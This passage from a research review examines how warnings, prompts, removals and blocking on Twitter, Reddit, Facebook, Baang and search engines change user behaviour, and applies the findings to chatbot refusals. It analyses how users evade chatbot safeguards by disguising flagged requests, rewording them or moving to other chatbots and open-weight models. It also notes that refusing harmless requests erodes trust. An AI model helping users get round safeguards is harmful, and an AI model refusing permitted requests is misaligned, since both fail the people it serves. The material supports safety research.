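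The new messages had no detectable effect on searching. The odds that a search would trigger a warning were an estimated 8% lower after the change, but the margin of error ran from a 25% fall to a 13% rise. The share of clicks for help nearly doubled, from 8.7% to 15.7%, but Ahmia keeps no record of individual users, so nobody could check whether people who clicked searched again afterwards. A company that tracks only clicks can't tell whether its warnings stop people from searching.

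The Ahmia results also suggest that people will accept help without a believable threat of being caught. Police can't easily trace searches on Tor, yet Ahmia's users clicked on help far more often than Google's did. The rates are not directly comparable, because Ahmia's is per search and Google's is per session. Ahmia's users also had little else to click on, since the page offered only help and a survey.

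### Twitter's prompt before an offensive reply

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes a six-week field experiment that Twitter ran with 219,052 users who tried to post an offensive reply in English. Twitter assigned half of them to see a prompt asking whether they wanted to review the reply before posting it. They could then post it unchanged, edit it or delete it. The other half posted as usual.

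Twitter published how often people chose each option, and Katsaros and colleagues examined a sample of 100 edits to see what had changed. Together, these figures give roughly the following results:

| What the user did | Out of 100 prompts |
|---|---|
| Posted the reply unchanged | 69 |
| Deleted it | 9 |
| Edited it to be milder | 8 |
| Edited it, but left it about as offensive | 13 |
| Edited it to be more offensive | 1 |

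The eight milder replies are safer substitutes that the users wrote themselves. Someone who removes an insult but keeps the argument has still said most of what they wanted to say, in their own words. This may be why the prompt left the total number of replies about the same. The celebrity videos in Nigeria, by contrast, reduced posts of every kind.

Many of the other edits were cosmetic. In 23 of the 100 edits, the user changed nothing of substance, and in 18 they disguised a swear word with asterisks or other characters. Counting every edit as an improvement would nearly triple the apparent number of safer replies.

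Over the six weeks, users in the prompted group posted an average of 5.8 offensive replies each, 6.4% fewer than the 6.2 in the control group. The difference was modest partly because most people ignored the prompt. Also, only about a third of offensive replies qualified for one, in part because Twitter limited prompts to two per person per day.

Prompted users also wrote fewer offensive replies later. By the end of the experiment, 12.9% fewer people in the prompted group than in the control group had written at least five replies that qualified for a prompt. The paper's discussion gives this figure as 20%, which doesn't match its counts. By a rough calculation from the published figures, about three quarters of the total reduction came from replies that people deleted or made inoffensive when prompted, and the rest from replies they never wrote.

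Katsaros and colleagues interpret the later decline as a sustained change in behaviour. Another, simpler possibility is that deleting an insult ends an argument that would have led to several more. Consistent with this, replies from other people were offensive slightly less often in the prompted group (2.9% against 3.1%). The prompts also continued throughout the six weeks, so the experiment does not show whether the change would have persisted without them.

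The Twitter experiment also cannot show whether the prompt worked by telling people that their words might offend, by showing them that Twitter had noticed, or by adding a step before posting. To isolate the effect of the pause, Twitter would have needed a second group that got the same pause without a message about offence. The prompt was based on the theory that people post insults in the heat of the moment. If that is true, a pause alone could be enough.

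### How quickly people get used to an interruption

Habituation means that people respond less to a warning as they see it more often. The clearest evidence comes from Twitter, which could follow the same people across prompts. When first prompted, users deleted 11% of their replies. With each further prompt, they became more likely to post the reply unchanged.

People who went on to receive five or more prompts deleted their first prompted reply as often as people who received only one, but they responded less to later prompts. The decline was therefore not just because the most abusive users received the most prompts. Some people who were prompted repeatedly may have begun to tone down their replies before trying to post them, so later prompts would have appeared only on replies they were determined to post.

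On Pornhub, the response to the chatbot fell most sharply after the first three months, and requests for information fell faster than the number of times the chatbot appeared. Scanlan and colleagues think it often appeared to people who had already seen it, but they could not check this because they could not track individuals.

Clicks on Ahmia did not decline during the 70 days of new messages, but they had not declined in the previous 70 days either, when Ahmia showed the same message throughout. This steady total does not rule out habituation, because people may already have been used to the earlier message, or newcomers may have kept replacing those who had stopped noticing it. *Preventive Pathways* (2026), a report on the same campaign by Protect Children, the Finnish charity involved in it, recommends rotating messages to reduce habituation. Rotation is sensible, but the campaign did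 not test it.

A chatbot company can follow users across conversations, so it could measure habituation much as Twitter did. Habituation would also appear sooner, because a person who keeps rewording a request can see the same warning five times in ten minutes, whereas Twitter users saw at most two prompts a day.

### Anger, panic and workarounds

Warnings often annoy people, but there is less evidence that they make the unwanted behaviour worse. Every warning in Prichard's experiments reduced attempts to enter the site. When Twitter prompted users to reconsider a reply, about 3% of edits made the reply more offensive. This happened after fewer than one in every 100 prompts, and users deleted their replies more than ten times as often.

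Some Pornhub users typed abuse at the chatbot, and some insisted they had done nothing wrong. Some people who contacted the helpline were terrified that the police were coming, and others were angry that staff could not remove the warning so they could carry on. At least one person told the chatbot that the search had been accidental. When someone has searched by mistake, a deterrent message can cause distress without preventing anything.

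One student in Kaiser and colleagues' study usually obeyed browser warnings but tried to get past this one when he realised it was about disinformation, not malware. He disliked being told what he could read. Seven participants said that earlier false alarms or overly strict filters had taught them to distrust warnings. Chatbot users who have had harmless requests refused may distrust warnings too.

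Survey results are more favourable. Protect Children surveyed more than 6,000 people who were searching for illegal images. Of those who had seen a warning before, 17% said they had clicked for help or information, and three in four said they had reflected on their behaviour or changed it. The second figure combines people who stopped with people who thought about it and carried on. The survey could also have missed people whom a warning had stopped for good, because they would not have been searching when it appeared.

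### Interrupting a chatbot user

Like Twitter's prompt, the optional pause on flagged requests to Anthropic's Fable models lets users edit what they wrote before continuing. If they respond as Twitter users did, some will write a safer request, some will change nothing that matters, and some will disguise the part that got it flagged.

Disguised wording matters more in a chatbot request than in an insult, because a disguised request can obtain instructions that the original would not, while an insult written with asterisks is still roughly the same insult. Anthropic would therefore need to read the edited requests, or have a model classify them, to know whether pausing leads users to make safer requests or to disguise harmful ones better.

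Extra effort will probably deter chatbot users less than it deters website visitors, because rewording a request takes little more work than writing an ordinary follow-up. Offering an alternative that serves the user's purpose might be more effective, as the easy alternatives were for Kaiser's participants.

A reminder that the company reviews flagged conversations might deter curious users, as the police message did in Prichard's experiment. It could also frighten people who need help, and it gives determined users a reason to switch to an open model running on their own computer, where no company can see the conversation.

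## Removal and blocking: whether users stop or go elsewhere

Users can click through a warning page, but when a platform deletes a post or a search engine filters its results, they can no longer reach the material on that service. Removal and blocking are therefore the closest large-scale parallels to a chatbot's refusal, although they apply to material another person has already made rather than text the chatbot would have to write.

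Most studies of removal measure unwanted activity on the service that did the removing. Few had data on what people did after leaving, so a drop in that activity may mean that people stopped or that they continued elsewhere.

### A telephone social network in Pakistan

*The spread of (mis)information* (Hirshleifer, Naseem and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment on Baang, a Pakistani social network that people use by phoning in. Callers press keys to choose what to hear, and they can record posts or comment on, like and share other people's. Most users are young men with modest education.

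The experiment ran from late June to late August 2020 and concerned false claims about COVID-19. Its 3,698 users belonged to three groups:

- In the control group, posts appeared immediately, and moderators took down a false claim only if users had flagged it.
- In the "never post" group, moderators reviewed every post first, and false claims never appeared.
- In the "sunshine" group, moderators also reviewed every post first, but they let false claims appear, each followed by a recorded rebuttal.

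Callers in all three groups could also listen to seven official posts of health advice. Nobody told them about the review, so for the second group it was closer to a silent safeguard than an open refusal. Ordinary moderation seems to have removed nothing in the control group. Users flagged 459 posts, and moderators judged that none contained misinformation.

On average, the two treatment groups each had about 43 fewer daily users than the control group, a difference of 19%. Those who did call spent 26% less time listening, so total listening time was 42% lower. These figures combine the two treatments, but the results for what people heard are available for each one. They cover the 2,077 users who had found Baang themselves or received an invitation before the experiment began:

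| Average listening per user over two months | Control | Never post | Sunshine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official advice | 80 seconds | 62 seconds | 59 seconds |
| Useful posts by other users | 21 seconds | 13 seconds | 12 seconds |
| False claims | 8 seconds | 0 seconds | 12 seconds |

Never posting false claims reduced the misinformation the average user heard by less than eight seconds, but it also reduced the reliable information they heard by almost half a minute. The sunshine group heard about as much reliable information as the never-post group. It heard 12 seconds of misinformation, compared with 8 in the control group, but that difference could be due to chance. The drop in reliable information heard is statistically significant for the two treatments combined, but narrowly misses the usual threshold for each one separately.

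The experiment did not test whether users came to believe fewer false claims. In a phone survey several months later, 95% of a random sample of users trusted the official posts more than other users' posts about COVID-19, but this measured trust in general and did not compare the three groups. In the same sample, 99% said they preferred a moderated platform, but their behaviour during the experiment suggests otherwise. This is another reason to be wary of judging safeguards by what people say about them.

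### Missing falsehoods or late posts

The 19% fall may have had little to do with removing false claims. Only about 30 of the 13,315 posts users recorded contained COVID-19 misinformation. The average person in the control group heard eight seconds of it in two months, so removing it can hardly explain a 42% fall in listening.

Reviewing every post also delayed the harmless ones. In both treatment groups, posts on other subjects appeared an average of 67 minutes late, and 44% of the users whose own posts were late checked the main feed before those posts appeared. Among people who posted at least once, the treatment and control groups used Baang about equally until their first post, after which use declined faster in the treatment groups.

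Hirshleifer and colleagues also found some evidence that people liked the misinformation. In the control group, users spent more time on Baang after first hearing a false claim than after hearing a comparable post without one, but not when a rebuttal followed the claim. Removal and delay may each be part of the explanation, though the delay affected far more posts. A fourth group with delays and no removal would have separated the two effects. The researchers decided against one because reviewing posts in advance always causes some delay.

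The trial's public registry entry, Hirshleifer (2022), *The spread of (mis)information*, dates from two years after the experiment, so it can't show whether the researchers chose their outcomes in advance. Random assignment still makes the trial better evidence than most on how moderation affects use of a service.

The delay suggests a risk for chatbot companies whose safeguards affect every user. A filter that slows every answer, or interrupts many harmless ones, could drive away people who never wanted anything dangerous. The company would then record fewer harmful requests partly because it had fewer users.

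Baang's records also don't show what callers do after they hang up. In the random sample, 91% used WhatsApp at least once a day, and WhatsApp did not moderate messages. Someone who spent less time on Baang and more in WhatsApp groups might have heard more false claims overall. Hirshleifer and colleagues say they cannot estimate this, but they cite earlier research suggesting that people who cut down on social media replace little of the information they lose.

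### A browser extension that followed people to other sites

One experiment tracked people beyond the platforms where it hid content. According to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), a summary by one of the researchers, 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube installed a browser extension that recorded their activity on social media and other websites. For six weeks in the summer of 2022, the extension randomly hid posts and comments that an algorithm rated as toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or hostile.

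In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues report that people who saw less toxic content spent less time on the three platforms, and their own posts were less toxic. They also turned to other social media platforms, where the extension hid nothing. Facebook's records alone would have shown people using Facebook less, but not that some of that use had moved to other platforms.

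This is the best evidence here that removing content can lead people to use other services, because who saw less of it was decided at random and the researchers could see what those people did elsewhere. But the change was in time spent on social media, which does not establish that people went looking for insults on the other platforms. They may have found their usual feeds less interesting. In a separate survey experiment, toxic content aroused people's curiosity, which might explain why they spent more time elsewhere when they saw less of it.

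The participants also hadn't asked for the posts that disappeared. A chatbot user who is refused knows what is missing and can make the same request elsewhere.

### Bans and quarantines on Reddit

Reddit consists of thousands of forums called subreddits, and in 2015 it banned several devoted to hatred of particular groups. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found Reddit's community bans reduced hate speech on the site. Reddit has also quarantined subreddits, which makes them less visible without closing them. Two studies found that quarantines reduced activity by new users.

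A quarantine adds friction mainly for people who have not yet found the forum, since regular members already know where it is.

These studies measured behaviour on Reddit, so a fall in hate speech there could mean that members gave it up or took it to another website. Some members did move to other sites. Later research found that certain groups of users who stayed became more toxic after bans. After Reddit quarantined and then banned r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, users shared more links to low-quality sources.

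When Reddit took action against r/The_Donald and r/Incels, both communities set up their own websites and urged members to follow. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2020) compared activity and content before and after each move, for the communities as a whole and for individual users. Activity fell, but some measures of toxicity or radicalisation rose.

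Such a rise can happen without anyone becoming more extreme. Suppose a forum has 900 mild members and 100 hostile ones, and 200 of the mild members and 80 of the hostile ones follow it to a new site. The hostile share rises from 10% to 29%, even though the number of hostile members falls. Following individual users, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did, helps distinguish this change in membership from a change in people's behaviour.

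Their study covered only the one destination each community had chosen. A member who joined a different extremist forum instead would have been missing from the comparison, and it would be a mistake to count that person as having stopped.

The fall in activity may also be larger than a chatbot company could expect. Communities lose many members when they have to regroup somewhere new, whereas a chatbot user can move without anyone else.

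### Newcomers who leave a hate forum

People can also leave because of how others respond to them. Hickey and colleagues studied 49,539 newcomers to 104 hate subreddits, all of whom had used hate speech in their first comment. They matched similar users in groups of three: one who had received no reply, one who had received counterspeech (a reply opposing the hate), and one who had received some other reply.

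Newcomers who received counterspeech were less likely to continue posting in that subreddit, whereas those who received a hateful reply were more likely to. Hickey and colleagues suggest that people who are so easily dissuaded may only have been toying with the ideas. This is plausible, but the study measured whether they kept posting in the same forum. Someone who disliked the criticism could have moved to a forum with fewer critics, or stopped posting but kept reading.

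The tone of the counterspeech made no clear difference to whether newcomers stayed, but hostile counterspeech made further hostility more likely in the same discussion. A refusal that scolds the user could similarly start an argument without making the user more likely to drop the request. The comparison is loose because a stranger's reply in front of other members has social consequences that a chatbot's reply does not. The matching also can't rule out that the newcomers whose comments drew counterspeech were already less committed.

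### Facebook's removal of antivaccine content

In December 2020 Facebook announced that it would remove false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, along with accounts that repeatedly posted them. It extended the policy to other vaccines in February 2021. In *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023) tracked 114 antivaccine pages, where only administrators can post, and 92 antivaccine groups, where any member can. By the end of February 2022, 37 of the pages and 28 of the groups were no longer on Facebook.

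The researchers projected the trends from the year before the removals and compared them with what followed. Engagement here means all shares, comments, likes and other reactions:

| Difference from the earlier trend | Antivaccine pages | Antivaccine groups |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 51% lower | 68% lower |
| Engagement | 27% lower | 33% higher |
| 95% interval for engagement | 72% lower to 90% higher | 5% to 69% higher |

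The number of posts fell substantially, but people did not clearly engage less with antivaccine content. In the groups, each remaining post appears to have attracted roughly four times as much engagement as the trend predicted. The estimate for pages is too imprecise to rule out either a large fall or a large rise.

Facebook's removals would have looked much more successful if Broniatowski and colleagues had counted only posts. Their simulation of the platform matched the later data best when they assumed that the removals had shifted demand to the remaining pages and groups instead of reducing it. They argue that Facebook's design helps people who lose one source quickly find another. Pages link to one another and can run groups, and popular posts from either appear in users' feeds.

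This conclusion is less certain because the removals began just as the first COVID-19 vaccines became available, when interest in vaccines would have surged anyway. Engagement might have risen even further without the removals. Comparing antivaccine groups with provaccine ones should help account for this, and engagement did not rise significantly more in the antivaccine groups. But the study had only eight provaccine groups.

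There were also signs of movement off Facebook. Links to BitChute, Rumble and Gab, which are alternatives to the largest video and social media sites, became about three times as common in the antivaccine pages and groups. YouTube and Twitter were removing COVID-19 misinformation during the same period, so some of the links may have led to video makers who had left those sites. Broniatowski and colleagues had public totals, not records of individuals, so they could not tell how many people clicked the links or whether fans of a deleted page became active in a surviving group.

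### Search engines that blocked child abuse material

In 2013 Google and Microsoft removed sexual images of children from their search indexes, filtered the results of related searches and began showing warnings. *Web-based child pornography* (Steel, 2015) used public search statistics to track 72 terms associated with such material. Searches for these terms on Google fell by 67% in about a year, while searches for adult pornography stayed steady.

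Steel then checked whether the searches had moved to Yandex, a Russian search engine that had not introduced similar controls. Searches there for the same terms did not change. This is useful evidence against a large shift to Yandex, because Google is so much bigger that even a small share of its lost searches should have been noticeable there.

However, Steel concludes that people looking for this material had discovered Yandex before the blocking and had been using it consistently. In searches from the United States, the terms were 33 times as common on Yandex as he would have expected from Americans' overall use of the site. A study that measures only the rise after a block will miss determined people who left earlier.

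Steel could not tell whether people had moved to file-sharing networks or the dark web. They may also have changed their search terms. About 20% of the most popular terms changed between 2009 and 2014, and if researchers tracked a fixed list, a switch to a new code word would look like a fall in searches.

The 67% could also have several causes. Google and Microsoft removed the material, filtered results and displayed warnings at about the same time, after the British prime minister publicly demanded action. Some people may have stopped because there was nothing left to find, and others because the news made them fear the police. The later study of Google's new warning does not isolate the effect of blocking either, because Google was already filtering results in all the countries the study compared.

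Umbach and colleagues also could not see whether users moved to other services, and they counted repeat searches only within one session, which lasts a day at most.

### How a fall on one service overstates the total fall

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 harmful requests a week, and the number falls to 600 after the company tightens its rules. The company reports a 40% reduction. But if users took 100 of the 400 missing requests to other services, harmful requests across all services fell by only 300, or 30% of the original 1,000.

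The requests that move may also do more harm than they would have done before, for example because the new service has weaker safeguards. A simple formula includes both effects:

total fall in harm = f × (1 − d × w)

Here f is the fall on the original service, d is the share of the missing requests that moved, and w is how harmful a moved request is compared with one on the original service before the change. With f at 40%, the results are:

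| Share of missing requests that moved | Equally harmful elsewhere (w = 1) | Twice as harmful elsewhere (w = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% fall | 40% fall |
| A quarter | 30% fall | 20% fall |
| Half | 20% fall | No change |
| Three quarters | 10% fall | 20% rise |

The company would report the same 40% in every row. If the requests that move elsewhere are no more harmful than before, displacement can at most cancel the benefit. If they are twice as harmful, total harm rises once more than half of the missing requests have moved.

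The formula assumes that all the missing requests were equally harmful, but the few that move elsewhere may come disproportionately from determined users. If a company loses 390 idle requests and ten serious ones, and only the serious ones move, d is 2.5%, yet the policy may have prevented almost none of the harm that mattered.

None of the removal studies provides a value of d for chatbots. The 26% figure from crime research is the share of cases in which researchers detected any displacement, not the share of crimes that moved, so it is not a value of d. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues come closest to measuring d because they could observe both the platforms that lost activity and some of those that gained it, but they measured social media use, not dangerous requests.

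The opposite error is also possible. Many people use several chatbots, so a user who opens a second one after a refusal might have done so anyway. To estimate d, researchers would have to compare how often people turn to another service after a refusal and after other replies.

### Where a refused chatbot user can go

Someone whose request for firing figures has failed has several options, and the company that refused can see only some of them:

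| Next step | Can the first company see it? | Evidence from chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the request in the same chat | Yes | Counts from large public logs |
| Ask again in a new chat | Yes, if it links the user's chats | Individual examples, but no overall rate |
| Ask another company's chatbot | No | An interview, surveys of general use and investigations of organised abuse |
| Run an open-weight model | No | Investigations of organised abuse |
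| Use a search engine | Usually not | No measurement in the studies of refusals |

Rewording is the only one of these that researchers have counted on a large scale. The woman who took her questions about prayer from ChatGPT to Gemini is an example of switching, but one case doesn't show how common switching is.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the files needed to run it. Setting one up on a home computer takes more effort than opening another chatbot, so probably only determined or technically skilled users do it. But other companies also offer open-weight models through ordinary websites, so a user may move to a model with weaker safeguards without any special effort or skill.

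Moving to a search engine could be less harmful. The user has to find and read the material instead of receiving instructions tailored to their situation, and the search engine may show a warning or an advertisement for help. But the full instructions may be on the first page of results. A company that runs both a chatbot and a search engine, as Google does, could in principle track moves from one to the other by people signed in to both.

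A browser extension like the one Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used could record visits to other chatbots and search engines in the same browser, but it would miss phone apps and models running on the user's own computer. People with something to hide would be unlikely to install it, so it would reveal more about harmless and curious users than about determined ones.

The platforms and search engines in these studies mostly took something away without offering anything that served the same purpose. Replacing harmful output with safer text might therefore keep more users from leaving, at least when the safer text can serve their purpose.
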